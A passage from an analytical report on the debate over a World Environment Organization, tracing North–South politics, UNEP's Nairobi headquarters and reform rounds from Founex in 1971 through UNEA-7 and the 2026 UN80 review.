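Critics reply that no major government has put all its environmental work into one ministry. Even with a WEO, the World Bank and the Food and Agriculture Organization would still need their own environmental staff, as agriculture ministries do. The national comparison therefore supports a strong environmental body among others, which is closer to an upgraded UNEP than to a full merger. The comparison also omits that a cabinet or prime minister can settle a dispute between two ministries, while nobody at the UN can do this for its agencies.

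Centralizing could save poorer countries money by bringing negotiations to one place. Nyekwere lists the cities where governments have negotiated over ozone, from Vienna and Montreal to Bangkok, Beijing and Ouagadougou, and quotes a description of the process as a "travelling diplomatic circus". If a WEO held its meetings at a permanent seat, poorer countries could keep small "environmental embassies" there, whose staff would gain experience from one negotiation to the next. Völkerrechtsblog's *On the Power of Formation* (2023), a more recent case for a global organization, also lists wider participation as a benefit. But governments could get most of this benefit without a new organization if they agreed to meet in the same city.

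### What separate treaties make possible

Governments can also use separate treaties to try out different rules. The parties to the ozone treaty adopted their double-majority voting rule in 1990, and governments gave the reformed Global Environment Facility a similar procedure in 1994. Biermann and Simonis borrowed the rule for their world organization, so they relied on an experiment that the fragmented system had made possible.

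A failed experiment under one treaty can damage another. The carbon credits for HFC-23 were also an experiment, and some of the damage fell on the ozone treaty, whose parties had not designed them. Testing payments to factories may be riskier for other treaties than testing a voting rule, which is fairly safe. A central organization could also run trials. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl, for example, would combine their global agency with decisions made at many levels of government, as locally as possible.

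Hanschel thinks merging COPs could sacrifice focused bargaining and the expertise that people build by working on one subject for years. This would be a serious loss, but it would come from merging negotiations. Sharing administration, such as a payroll office, would not make a chemist who advises the Stockholm Convention less expert. Nyekwere notes that separate secretariats also make their host countries more committed to the treaties.

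Separate bodies can also limit the damage when a government withdraws. When the United States left WHO, one decision removed the biggest donor from WHO's work on every disease it covers. A government that wanted to abandon all its environmental commitments would have to leave many treaties one by one. Morin and Kim have this kind of resilience in mind. But the treaties are not fully independent. Several rely on the Global Environment Facility, so a cut by its main donors would affect all of those at once.

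A choice of forums can help governments that want to act, but in the HFC dispute it also helped those that opposed controls. Supporters could turn to the Montreal Protocol, while opponents could insist that HFCs belonged under the climate regime. The net benefit depends on whether governments use the choice to find a body that can act or to keep an issue away from a body that might act.

### Which designs survive?

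Free riding is as much a problem for the present system as for any other design, so it gives no reason to prefer separate treaties. Najam's worry about wasted effort applies to every reform, though founding a specialized agency would take far more effort than sharing staff.

The objections about packages, lost expertise and the loss of a choice of forum apply mainly to designs that merge decision-making. They have little force against the UNEO, which would have left the COPs in charge. Critics could object instead that the UNEO would have changed very little.

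Advocates can answer warnings of damage by saying that an upgraded UNEP would leave the treaties alone. If critics then call the upgrade pointless, advocates can cite conflicts such as the one over HFCs, but an upgraded UNEP could not have settled that conflict because it would not have decided for both treaties. Its supporters need to show that a larger staff, better information and perhaps steadier funding would justify negotiating a new treaty. Oberthür and Gehring accept that shared secretariats and coordinated reporting could bring modest savings, but governments can have both without a WEO.

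## How did North–South politics shape the debate?

Governments have judged plans for a WEO partly by who would pay for it, who would control it and where it would be based. The industrialized "North" and the developing "South" disagreed about these questions when they set up UNEP in 1972, and again over each later plan.

### What developing countries feared in 1971

As the UN prepared for the 1972 Stockholm conference, many people in developing countries doubted that the environment had much to do with them. The head of the conference therefore invited 27 experts to meet in Founex, near Geneva, in June 1971. Gamani Corea of Ceylon's central bank chaired the meeting. *Development and Environment* (United Nations, 1971) reprints the experts' report and records that regional seminars in Bangkok, Addis Ababa, Mexico City and Beirut strongly endorsed it.

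The panel argued that pollution in rich countries came from development, while the main environmental problems of poor countries, such as dirty water, bad housing and disease, came from the lack of it. These problems threatened people's lives, and development would cure most of them. The panel did not think growth was enough, since in many countries it had brought unemployment and inequality, and dams and pesticides could also do damage. But it wanted each country to decide how much growth to give up for a cleaner environment.

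The panel also described what developing countries feared from environmental policy in the North. If a rich country tightened its pollution rules, its factories' costs would rise, and the owners might demand a tax or ban on imports from countries with looser rules. The panel called this "neo-protectionism". It accepted that a country might refuse fruit with traces of the pesticide DDT, provided governments agreed on the limits. It worried much more about restrictions based on how a product was made, because almost any poor country's exports could fail such a test.

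Aid was the other main worry. Rich countries might spend the money on their own slums and rivers, or favour environmental projects that the recipients thought less urgent. Donors might also hold up projects while they applied their own environmental standards, as seemed to have happened with some hydroelectric dams. Aid might also buy less. The panel mentioned vague estimates that cleaner technology cost 5 to 20 per cent more, and many loans had to be spent on the lender's own goods. At the top of that range, a $100 million loan would buy only what $83 million had bought before.

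These were forecasts, and the UN conceded that it had too little information to predict the net effect on poor countries. The panel thought some of the fears might be exaggerated. It also saw opportunities, for example if worries about synthetic materials revived demand for natural ones. The Founex report is therefore good evidence of what developing countries feared, but not of how much environmental policy later harmed them.

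### The Stockholm bargain

In response to many of these fears, the UN's preparatory report recommended that governments agree not to use the environment as a pretext for closing their markets, and that they work out compensation where stricter standards hurt poor countries' exports. It also recommended that they not expect every country to apply the same standards to an industrial process unless the damage affected other countries. This last recommendation would have limited any world organization, since it left each country to deal with most pollution within its own borders.

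Some of the safeguards became weaker between Founex and Stockholm. The Founex panel had said that the GATT, the trade treaty, "should undertake" to monitor new environmental barriers to trade. In the action plan they adopted at Stockholm, governments asked the GATT and the UN's trade and development conference only to "consider" doing so.

The arrangements of 1972 were in effect an unwritten bargain. Developing countries accepted a permanent UN programme on a subject that many of them had considered a distraction. In return they got promises on trade, most of the seats on UNEP's council and, after a contest, its headquarters, but no assured funding. The Founex panel had said that poor countries would need additional money to cover research, lost exports and more expensive projects, and had discussed a special fund. Governments instead created the Environment Fund, which relied on voluntary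 contributions.

### How Nairobi won the headquarters

Thirteen countries, six Western and seven developing, offered to host the new body, according to The Star's *Inside the diplomatic moves that brought UNEP to Nairobi* (2021). The proposed cities included Geneva, London, New York, Vienna, Mexico City and New Delhi, as The Standard's *How Kenya won battle to host UNEP in Nairobi* recounts. Delegates at Stockholm could not choose, so they left the decision to the General Assembly.

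Kenya based its case on fairness. Joseph Odero-Jowi, its ambassador to the UN, pointed out that no UN agency had its headquarters in the Third World and called on New York, Geneva, London and Vienna to withdraw. At one point Kenya's foreign minister, Njoroge Mungai, reportedly flew home because defeat looked certain. UNEP (2014) credits Kenya's eventual victory to lobbying that persuaded other African states and the Group of 77 (G77), the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, to support a headquarters in Africa.

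The UN General Assembly chose the location of the environment secretariat on 15 December 1972, the day it created UNEP. Its resolution, *Location of the environment secretariat* (1972), noted that all UN headquarters were in North America and Western Europe, then placed the secretariat "in a developing country" and, in a separate paragraph, in Nairobi. The resolution passed with 128 votes in favour and none against, but only after the contest over the location had been settled. The argument that fairness required a developing country applied equally to New Delhi and Mexico City, so Kenya also needed the support of its neighbours.

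Ivanova writes that Kenya and other developing countries saw the Nairobi headquarters as a way to gain influence in the UN. It has also become a large investment. *Infrastructure Investment and Expansion*, a page from the UN Office at Nairobi, records that Kenya gave 100 acres for UNEP in 1972 and another 40 in 1975 for UN-Habitat, the UN's programme on cities. Nairobi is still the UN Secretariat's only headquarters in the global South, and its expansion includes an assembly hall on a scale the UN otherwise has only in New York and Geneva.

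Later reforms threatened Kenya's position as UNEP's host or promised to strengthen it. The members of a new specialized agency would have to choose its location. Kenya could therefore welcome an upgrade of UNEP in Nairobi and oppose an otherwise identical organization that left its location open. A merger of treaty secretariats would raise the same question for every city that hosts one. At the 2012 Rio conference, governments promised to gradually consolidate UNEP's headquarters functions in Nairobi. The UN Environment Assembly's *Draft resolution on the implementation of paragraph 88 (a)–(h)* (2017) shows that five years later they were still discussing how to carry out the paragraph containing that promise.

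### What developing countries still want

The worries of 1971 resurfaced at the seventh session of the UN Environment Assembly (UNEA-7) in Nairobi in December 2025. *UNEA-7 reaffirms Rio principles, advances global environmental action* (Chatterjee, 2025) quotes Brazil speaking for the BRICS countries, listed as Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Brazil insisted that environmental measures must not become "a disguised restriction on international trade", almost the same demand the Founex panel had made 54 years earlier.

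Many developing countries also make their support for new commitments depend on money. The African Group told the assembly that countries could carry out its resolutions only with predictable finance, technology and training. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) describes a proposal, in talks on drug-resistant microbes in the environment, to make any commitments conditional on financial support for developing countries. It also reports that when India proposed a resolution on wildfires, a few developed countries wanted to add that states would share technology only on "voluntary and mutually agreed terms". The African Group objected to such wording because it weakened promises that rich countries had already made under other treaties.

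Past experience gives developing countries reason to insist. Governments made many of their requests to UNEP at this session "subject to the availability of resources". They also approved $200 million for the Environment Fund over two years, although the Fund had never raised $100 million in a single year. A WEO could take on more tasks on the same terms, leaving developing countries with a larger organization but no more help.

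Developing countries could also lose control over decisions in a new organization. They have a large majority in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote. Kennan's agency would have shut most of them out, and even Biermann and Simonis's voting rule would have let the industrialized countries block their proposals. Funds can be even harder for poor countries to control, because donors can stop paying if they dislike the decisions.

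UNEP's draft work programme at UNEA-7 referred to "informing and influencing" policy through other UN bodies, including the Human Rights Council and the Security Council. Saudi Arabia led the objections, with support from Egypt, Brazil, China, Russia and others. The secretariat removed the names of these bodies and the word "influencing", and added that UNEP would work under the assembly's guidance. The dispute shows that some governments would rather have a UNEP they can supervise than one with more influence. Fear of losing a vote cannot fully explain their objections, since China and Russia have vetoes in the Security Council.

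Developing countries also worry that an environmental organization would separate the environment from development. In response, they usually invoke the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which governments adopted at Rio in 1992. It requires all countries to protect the environment, but richer countries must do more because they have caused more of the damage and have more money. The African Group complained that others had tried to weaken references to the principle at UNEA-7, where ministers reaffirmed all the Rio principles without naming this one. A purely environmental watchdog would give the principle little weight. Biermann and Simonis partly addressed this concern by including development in the name and mandate of their proposed organization.

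### What rich countries want

Donors have an interest in keeping contributions voluntary. A government that funds a UNEP project can choose what its money is for, and can stop paying if it is dissatisfied. If it owed dues, it would have to pay for whatever the members decided. The agency that UNEP sketched before Rio would have raised about $125 million a year in dues. A country assessed at 20 per cent would have owed $25 million a year but had only one vote.

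Recipients see the same arrangement as a way for donors to set priorities without a vote. At UNEA-7, Russia proposed a general fund to pay for all the assembly's decisions, not only those "favored by developed countries". Governments did not take up the idea and asked UNEP to seek more voluntary money, including "softly earmarked" contributions, which leave UNEP some choice about how to spend them.

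The United States has been the most reluctant of the large donors. At the end of UNEA-7 it dissociated itself from every resolution and decision, called for moving away from "bloated multilateralism" and said it was reviewing its membership and funding of international organizations. This was the position of one administration, but Oberthür and Gehring had noted a similar reluctance two decades earlier. A government that thinks the present assembly does too much is unlikely to ratify a treaty creating a stronger body.

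European governments have been more favourable. They backed agency status for UNEP in 2012, as did the African Union's members and, as *World Environment Organization* notes, several other developing countries, so support crossed the North–South divide. The change promised Europeans a stronger environmental body, and for Africans it could also raise the importance of Nairobi, where UNEP is based. These aims are compatible, but they would conflict if someone proposed moving a secretariat out of Europe.

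Several European cities host treaty secretariats. The climate secretariat is in Bonn, and Geneva has those of CITES, the mercury convention, and the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions. Hosts gain jobs, visiting delegations and easy access to the staff. They also have practical reasons to oppose a move, since it would cost money and some experts would resign rather than move to another continent. It is hard to tell how much of the resistance comes from these reasons and how much from a wish to keep the benefits.

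### Kenya, Brazil and the islands

Kenya and the African Union come closest to making a Southern case for a stronger UNEP. At UNEA-7, Kenya's president, William Ruto, said that a stronger UNEP, working closely with the rest of the UN, would make environmental governance more coherent, cheaper and more inclusive. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that Ruto also offered to host the next round of plastics talks in Nairobi. More meetings there would help Kenya, as well as African officials who cannot afford frequent trips to Geneva.

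Brazil and India stood to benefit less from the location and were more exposed to new obligations. In the BRICS statement they supported raising Nairobi's role, but as "a long-term objective" to be reached by consensus, which set no date and gave every government a chance to object. They wanted a stronger UNEP overseen by its member states and more money from developed countries. Both countries had also used the separation between treaties to their advantage in the HFC dispute.

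Saudi Arabia put even more weight on keeping the treaties apart. Chatterjee quotes its closing statement, which included the "strength and resilience of our independent MEAs" among the principles it would uphold. An oil exporter has an obvious reason to want other environmental bodies kept out of climate policy, but the Saudi delegate spoke of respecting mandates and did not give this reason.

Small island states, by contrast, usually want the UN Environment Assembly (UNEA) to be able to take up whatever threatens them. Vanuatu proposed a resolution on protecting deep-sea ecosystems, but withdrew it after other delegations argued that it belonged under the law of the sea. Tuvalu, speaking for the Pacific islands, praised the respectful tone of the talks, but Fiji complained that islands had to fight each year to keep wording that had once been uncontroversial. "If UNEA turns against us, where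 will we turn?" its delegate asked. Fiji called multilateral talks its "only avenue", whereas large countries can take a problem to another forum or bargain over it directly.

The alliances also crossed the North–South line. After governments failed to approve the summary of UNEP's main environmental assessment, Switzerland spoke in defence of independent science for 58 states, including Bangladesh, Ghana, Fiji and Mexico. Iran, another Southern state, instead cited the assessment's "shortcomings".

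### The headquarters resolution of 2025

Mexico raised the question of location again at UNEA-7 with a draft resolution on strengthening UNEP's Nairobi headquarters. The draft invited governments to consider hosting the secretariats and meetings of future environmental treaties there, according to Down To Earth's *UN Environmental Assembly drops resolution on strengthening UNEP Nairobi headquarters* (2025). At one stage, negotiators also discussed a passage calling for existing secretariats to be moved. The assembly could not have ordered such a move, but the passage would have put political pressure on the COPs.

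Down To Earth found strong support among delegates from developing countries. Ken Mwathe of BirdLife International, a conservation group, expected that bringing the secretariats together would save money, reduce travel and make administration easier. Mwathe also admitted that the draft was political and ambitious. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the savings or of the cost of moving, so neither side could support its case with figures.

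During the negotiations, some opponents rejected the idea of making Nairobi the global centre for environmental decisions, or wanted UNEP to become more efficient before it took on a larger role. Others said that moving existing secretariats would be enormously expensive and lose expertise. Another passage encouraged all states to seek accreditation to UNEP and consider opening permanent missions in Nairobi. Some delegations replied that the host country must not discriminate. They wanted the UN's legal privileges to cover the spouses and dependants of its staff, with protection for LGBTQI+ people, whom Kenyan law criminalizes. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not identify which delegations made each point.

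On 10 December Mexico withdrew the draft and submitted a new one. UNEP's table of the proposals, *OECPR-7 & UNEA-7 I Draft resolutions and decisions clustering* (2025), gives the new title as "Strengthening the role of the United Nations Environment Programme", which does not mention Nairobi. The critics still objected. *UNEA-7 Highlights* (Kantai, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) lists Switzerland, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom, Qatar and the EU among those that regretted the resubmission, partly because it left too little time for negotiation. UNEP's legal adviser replied that Mexico was within its rights because the rules allowed new proposals up to a day before the assembly considered them.

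Mexico withdrew the second draft on 12 December and reserved the right to present it again. Its delegate defended the text as a balanced response to the growing number of overlapping environmental processes and asked the assembly to give every resolution the same time and importance. Kenya urged governments to keep considering the matter.

Down To Earth reported that the assembly gave no explanation for dropping the draft. The record of the talks contains reasons, but it cannot show which was decisive, because there was no vote and most of the objectors are unnamed. Host-country interests probably mattered to Switzerland, but they cannot explain the position of Saudi Arabia or Qatar, which host none of the main treaty secretariats. Russia objected to the resubmission even though the BRICS statement, also issued in Russia's name, called for a greater role for Nairobi. Russia could easily support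 that general goal, but the draft would have required it to accept a particular text at short notice.

The assembly did adopt a resolution from Japan and Panama on cooperation among treaties. It asked UNEP to help interested countries prepare their national reports and to support cooperation among the biodiversity agreements, but it left every secretariat where it was. Several delegations were cautious even about this, because the treaties have different members and governing bodies.

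### Geneva or Nairobi for the pollution panel

Governments already had to decide where to put the secretariat of the new scientific panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025) lists the choice of host among the most contentious issues in the talks that created the panel. As UNEA-7 closed, Kenya asked governments to put the secretariat in Nairobi and noted that Africa's environment ministers supported this. Switzerland said at the same session that it was ready to host the secretariat.

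Switzerland argues that in Geneva the panel would be near the people it needs to work with. *Creation of a science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution*, from the French policy institute IDDRI, notes that the city has the chemicals conventions' secretariats, WHO and UNEP's European office. When Switzerland made its formal offer, its environment chief said the panel needed a secretariat that was "well-funded and well-connected", according to Swissinfo's *Geneva bids to host new global anti-pollution body*. The argument is sensible, but it always favours cities that already have many secretariats. Nairobi would lose every such contest unless governments also gave weight to fairness, as they did in 1972.

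The panel's first plenary met in Geneva in February 2026 and did not choose a location. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) reports that one member suggested deciding by simple majority and others opposed this. Members also agreed on only 12 of their 50 rules of procedure in the second reading and never formally adopted an agenda. They could not set up a trust fund, after some delegations warned that donors might attach conditions to their money and India, Russia and Saudi Arabia said the financial rules were unclear. Kenya asked the meeting to record its view that the resumed session should take place in Nairobi.

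## What did governments negotiate, and what came of it?

Governments have argued about where to put environmental bodies since 1972, but they did not seriously discuss a WEO at the UN until 1997. They returned to the question every few years after that. Nearly all the talks required consensus, so a few determined opponents could block a plan that many governments supported.

### From New York to Cartagena

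In June 1997 the General Assembly held a special session to review progress since the Rio conference five years earlier. Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, presented a proposal from Germany, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore for a global umbrella organization for environmental issues, with UNEP as a major pillar. Three of the four sponsors came from the South, so it was not simply a Northern plan. But the four governments offered no draft statute, budget or list of treaties, and delegates put much of their energy into a dispute over aid, which had fallen since Rio. The final document left out the umbrella organization and backed UNEP as the leading environmental authority in the UN, a phrase that UNEP's own council had adopted that February.

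Two years later the General Assembly accepted two less ambitious ideas from Töpfer's task force. One was the EMG, and the other was the Global Ministerial Environment Forum, a yearly meeting of environment ministers held together with UNEP's council. Any country could send a minister, but only the council's 58 elected members could take decisions.

Ministers meeting in Malmö in 2000 asked the coming summit in Johannesburg to consider a greatly strengthened structure for environmental governance. A group of ministers open to all governments then worked on the question for a year and finished in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 2002. Some Europeans hoped this would lead to a world environment organization, but the text the ministers agreed on called for a prudent approach and better use of existing bodies.

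In the Cartagena package, governments called for stronger science, more help for developing countries, a more active EMG and closer cooperation among treaties, which the chemicals conventions later took furthest. The package's most original part was a scale of suggested contributions to UNEP's Environment Fund, with each country's share set between 0.001 and 22 per cent. If UNEP wanted to raise $60 million in a year, it would suggest at most $13.2 million for the largest contributor and $600 for the smallest.

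The scale was voluntary, and governments could choose to pay on another basis. The United States declined to use it. More than 100 governments still contributed in 2003, a clear increase, which suggests that many small countries were willing to pay once a specific amount was suggested to them. The effect faded, and the number was down to 94 by the end of 2024.

Governments meeting in Cartagena could not agree on whether to open UNEP's council to every state. The Johannesburg summit called this an "important but complex issue" and passed it to the General Assembly, which left it unsettled for ten years.

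### France's campaign

The French president, Jacques Chirac, revived the larger idea in September 2003, when he proposed to the General Assembly that UNEP become the UNEO. France then gathered an informal group of 26 governments from North and South to work out the details, and the EU adopted the proposal. At the UN's World Summit in 2005, governments agreed to "explore the possibility of a more coherent institutional framework" for the environment, including a more integrated structure. This was enough for France to continue its efforts, but it did not commit any government to making changes.

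Chirac made a last push in Paris in February 2007, the day after the climate panel published a widely noticed report on the causes of global warming. In the Paris Call for Action, 46 governments asked for UNEP to become a full international organization modeled on WHO. China, India, Russia and the United States, the countries whose money or emissions mattered most, did not sign. The signatories, which came from several continents, formed a group of "friends" of the UNEO and met again in Morocco that spring.

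### The General Assembly consultations

Meanwhile the General Assembly had begun the exploration that the World Summit had promised. Its president asked two ambassadors, Enrique Berruga of Mexico and Peter Maurer of Switzerland, to chair informal consultations. In March 2006 the co-chairs proposed subjects that included coordination, policy advice, science, and better compliance with treaties "while respecting the legal autonomy of the treaties" (UN 2006). They held their first meetings that April.

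That condition was on the agenda before the talks began. The EU had no reason to object, because the UNEO would also have kept the treaties separate. Because of the condition, governments never discussed designs such as Esty's, which would have brought the treaties into one system.

In June 2007 the co-chairs published a paper that separated small improvements from a broader transformation of the system and recommended starting with the small improvements, an approach they called "ambitious incrementalism". A year later they circulated a draft resolution. It was too weak for governments that wanted a new organization and too ambitious for those content with UNEP as it was, and in February 2009 the co-chairs reported that they saw no prospect of agreement. Three years of talks had failed to produce agreement even on modest reform. A compromise might have succeeded earlier, but the Europeans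 had little incentive to accept one while the UNEO was still under consideration.

### The Nairobi–Helsinki Outcome

Discussion then moved from diplomats in New York to environment ministers, who had more to gain from a stronger UNEP. The council set up a small group of ministers in February 2009, and a second group replaced it a year later. The ministers agreed to decide what the system should do before discussing what form it should take, much as Oran Young had advised.

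The second group finished near Helsinki in November 2010. Its Nairobi–Helsinki Outcome listed the tasks that needed strengthening, among them the link between science and policy, a UN-wide environmental strategy and cooperation between related treaties. It then set out five institutional options:

- enhancing UNEP
- creating an umbrella organization for sustainable development
- creating a specialized agency such as a WEO
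- reforming the UN's economic council and its sustainable development commission
- streamlining the existing structures

The ministers left the two options on sustainable development to the wider preparations for Rio+20, the UN conference marking 20 years since the first Rio meeting. The remaining options were an improved UNEP, a new agency and a tidier version of the present system. The ministers did not choose among them, and any choice would not have bound the General Assembly. Starting with functions helped them agree on what was missing, but it did not settle the form because a programme and an agency could both carry out most of the tasks on the list.

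### Rio+20

By January 2012 the choice had narrowed further, to two alternative paragraphs on UNEP in the draft text for Rio+20. Under one, UNEP would remain a programme and open its council to all states. Under the other, governments would replace it with a specialized agency based in Nairobi, with a stronger mandate and "stable, adequate and predictable" funding.

The EU and the African Union wanted the agency. The United States led the opposition, and Japan, Canada and Russia also preferred to keep UNEP as a programme. The G77 could not take a side, because its African members favoured the agency and several of its larger members did not. Brazil, the host, wrote a compromise text that kept UNEP as a programme, and closed the negotiations on it before most heads of government arrived. François Hollande, the new French president, told the conference that he regretted that UNEP would remain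 a programme.

Paragraph 88 of the final document, *The Future We Want*, listed what UNEP would get instead. Every UN member would sit on its governing body. UNEP would receive "secure, stable, adequate and increased" funding from the UN's regular budget and from voluntary payments. It would lead the drafting of UN-wide environmental strategies, do more to help developing countries, and consolidate its headquarters functions in Nairobi. The next paragraph left environmental treaties autonomous and encouraged their parties to consider further steps towards coherence.

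Supporters of the agency didn't get the legal status they wanted, but they did win universal membership, which governments had put off since Cartagena. After ten years of delay, the change went through quickly. The General Assembly approved it that December and adopted the name UN Environment Assembly the following March. Opponents probably found universal membership easier to accept once the alternative was an agency.

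### What the assembly has changed

UNEP received some of the promised money. Its share of the UN regular budget rose from about $14 million in 2012–13 to about $35 million in 2014–15, and by Hunte's figures it reached $47.1 million in 2022–23. Every UN member must pay into the regular budget, so UNEP gained a little of the assured income that advocates of an agency had wanted. But the increase was only about $33 million per two-year period, a small part of UNEP's total income. The promised voluntary funding did much worse, with the Environment Fund missing its targets.

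UNEA also made two substantial decisions in March 2022, opening the negotiations on plastics and the talks that created the new panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. Andersen told the United Nations meeting in June 2026 that all new environmental treaties had to some degree come out of UNEA or its predecessor. That goes too far, since the General Assembly ran the negotiations on climate change and on the 2023 treaty protecting life in the high seas. Universal membership also deserves only part of the credit for launching treaty talks. The old council of 58 states launched talks on persistent organic pollutants in 1997 and on mercury in 2009, and both ended in treaties, while the plastics talks have not.

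A decision by 193 states may carry more weight than one by 58, though nobody has shown that governments comply with such decisions more often. Universal membership also means more governments can block a text. In December 2025 UNEP launched the seventh edition of its main scientific assessment, the Global Environment Outlook. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), delegates could not agree on how to reflect the assessment in their decisions, and eventually left it out of the decision on UNEP's strategy for the coming years. The ministers' declaration did welcome the assessment's launch.

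The promise of UN-wide strategies led to a voluntary framework for UN bodies in 2016. Ten years later, the UN's review still found their environmental work dispersed and the EMG underused. It also concluded that UNEA had "yet to realize its potential" as the universal body for the environment, according to slides that Dodds reproduces. Andersen co-chaired the review and serves the assembly it criticized, so the conclusion could reflect candour or be an argument for giving UNEP a bigger role. Saudi Arabia replied that UNEA was already meeting its potential.

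### The Global Pact

In 2017, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed a different response to the same complaint about fragmentation. His Global Pact for the Environment would have turned the main principles of environmental law into binding rules in a single treaty, without merging any organizations or treaties.

In May 2018, the General Assembly voted 143 to 5 to study gaps in environmental law and consider options, including an international instrument. The United States and Russia were among the five opposed. The working group that followed met three times in Nairobi in 2019 and operated by consensus. It recommended a political declaration rather than a treaty, and governments adopted the declaration in March 2022 for UNEP's fiftieth anniversary. The outcome shows that a large majority carries little weight when everyone must agree at the end. It does not prove that a small minority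 defeated a treaty, because many of the 143 had probably voted for a study without wanting one.

### The UN80 review

The latest round began with a shortage of money. Inter Press Service reports that the UN currently aims to cut spending by roughly 20 per cent and has already decided to move staff from expensive cities such as New York and Geneva to cheaper ones, including Bonn and Nairobi. Budget pressure may therefore bring more posts to Nairobi than the resolution Mexico withdrew in 2025 would have.

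The Secretary-General divided the UN80 Initiative into three parts: efficiency, the tasks governments have given the UN, and structural change. The detailed plan was released on 7 November 2025, according to *Action Plan Provides Coordination Framework for UN80 Initiative* by IISD, a Canadian research institute. The plan's Work Package 27, on the environment, asked Andersen and Stiell to assess present arrangements and propose "possible structural changes and programme realignments".

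Advocates of clustering saw the review as an opportunity. That winter Stakeholder Forum (2025) contributed a set of papers to it, including one by Hugo-Maria Schally on the biodiversity treaties and one by Stacey Azores on the climate treaties. In a later paper in the series, Jan-Gustav Strandenaes asked whether it was time to bring back the Global Ministerial Environment Forum, which governments had created in 1999 and later replaced with UNEA.

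Andersen and Stiell briefed governments on their first findings on 23 April 2026. According to IISD, the review found that UN bodies focus more on climate and biodiversity than on pollution, and that fragmented funding often undermines their cooperation. It found duplication in environmental science but no need for major structural reform there. The UN also asked governments how they wanted to raise UNEA's standing and deal with the dispersal of the treaties.

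The slides list 27 contributors to the review, including WHO, the UN Development Programme and most of the main treaty secretariats. The list omits the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Bank, although both strongly influence how countries use land and water. This limits what the review could settle, because a plan for UN-wide coordination depends most on the bodies with big programmes of their own.

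The plan also left open whether any decision would be needed. Under the timetable in UN (2026), dated 27 April, the Secretary-General would issue an information brief in September and send proposals to intergovernmental bodies only "if relevant".

### Ten recommendations and the replies

By mid-June the review had ten draft recommendations. On 16 June Stiell presented them to climate negotiators in Bonn, where participants broadly welcomed the progress. IISD (2026) reports that he suggested starting with practical cooperation among the climate, biodiversity and desertification conventions, while respecting their separate mandates. The General Assembly heard the same recommendations on 29 June. The table shows them beside delegations' replies from that day.

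| Draft recommendation | Replies on 29 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Recognize that a healthy environment supports peace, human rights and development | Russia said it went beyond the review's subject; Argentina said the secretariat should not make political proposals; Croatia and France liked the idea |
| 2. Help UNEA become the UN's main environmental forum | The EU, South Korea and Mexico were in favour; Saudi Arabia saw no need |
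| 3. Treat environmental science as a shared UN asset | Canada, Australia and New Zealand agreed; Russia called it unjustified |
| 4. Upgrade the EMG and let it report to the Secretary-General | Small island states asked how it would differ from the present EMG |
| 5. Explore consolidation where feasible | Saudi Arabia urged caution; Tajikistan wanted it to be gradual |
| 6. Coordinate the treaties' programmes of work | Small island states asked for details; Colombia wanted closer links among the three Rio conventions |
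| 7. Share administration and harmonize reporting | Uruguay welcomed lighter reporting; small island states asked how it would work |
| 8. Set up a UN-wide structure for coordination | The United Kingdom doubted that more structures would help; small island states asked what gap it would fill |
| 9. Create support centres that use AI, starting with climate | South Korea thought it worth exploring; Saudi Arabia thought it too early |
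| 10. Work directly with companies and investors | Russia and Saudi Arabia had reservations |

The fifth recommendation came closest to the old debate, though Andersen had ruled out the big conventions and named only the biodiversity treaties and the mercury convention as candidates. No delegation took up the idea of moving the mercury convention into the BRS structure. Switzerland, which hosts the secretariats concerned, wanted better coordination within the existing clusters and an independent evaluation before any reform.

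Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, "took note" of the recommendations, which in UN language means neither accepting nor rejecting them. It asked how the recommendations would help raise money for developing countries to carry out the treaties. Stiell had put the projected cost of implementing all the treaties at $5 trillion to $7 trillion a year, but the ten recommendations rely mainly on private investors and include no new public fund.

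Palau, speaking for the Alliance of Small Island States, saw some value in closer cooperation among treaties, especially for small countries, but insisted that any change respect the authority of each COP. In support it cited UNEP's 2013 decision on carrying out the Rio+20 promises and a General Assembly resolution from 2000. The alliance was thus using texts that earlier rounds had adopted to strengthen the system as grounds for limiting what a later round could do. The Pacific Islands Forum, to which Palau also belongs, was more favorable and hoped that a single point of access would make the UN easier to deal with.

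The EU's position had changed most since 2012. It praised the review and supported a stronger UNEA, but it wanted the UN to build on existing mandates and "not add new institutional layers". France complained about the mosaic of environmental organizations and backed the recommendations without mentioning a specialized agency. With the UN short of money, the EU and France, the two most persistent sponsors of a new organization, no longer asked for one.

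Russia described the present system as the result of decades of negotiation and a delicate balance of interests. It accepted UNEA as an addition to the treaties, but said that decisions must stay with each treaty's highest body. Saudi Arabia went further and argued that differences between treaties often reflect specialization rather than fragmentation. Both wanted to leave decisions with the treaties, as the review also proposed.

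A few governments wanted more. Brazil again proposed a permanent Climate Council to help carry out climate COP decisions, which it said would connect existing bodies without replacing any. Mexico wanted to concentrate environmental staff in Nairobi and cut the number of global meetings. The United States did not speak.

In reply, Andersen agreed that only the COPs could decide anything about their conventions. She said UN staff could do the analysis for consolidation, which governments could then accept or refuse, since 193 states could hardly do it themselves. She also said the upgraded EMG would give its members a reliable way to pass common approaches on to the UN's teams in each country. The members already agree on such approaches, for instance to plastic pollution, but have no reliable way to share them with those teams.

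### After the briefing

Stiell said that the co-chairs would send their report to the Secretary-General that week. It was to be revised once more and then feed into his wider UN80 report, due at the end of July. Andersen expected the Secretary-General to issue a short paper on the environment in August. As of 7 September he had not released the written UN80 report, and it is unclear whether he has done so since.

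António Guterres is stepping down and has little time left to act on the recommendations. BusinessGreen's *COP31* (2026) reports that in November, in his last speech to a climate summit as Secretary-General, he argued for climate action to "remain central" to the UN's work. His successor could still take up the recommendations, and some need only a decision by the Secretary-General. Those on UNEA would have to wait longer. Andersen hoped the assembly would discuss them at its next session, under a Jamaican president, and it normally meets every two years. Consolidating any treaties would then require separate decisions by their COPs.

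### What governments gave and what they refused

| What reformers asked for | What governments did |
|---|---|
| Better coordination among UN bodies | Agreed in 1999, 2002 and 2012, with another upgrade of the EMG proposed in 2026 |
| Stronger science and more help for developing countries | Agreed in 2002 and 2012, with little money attached |
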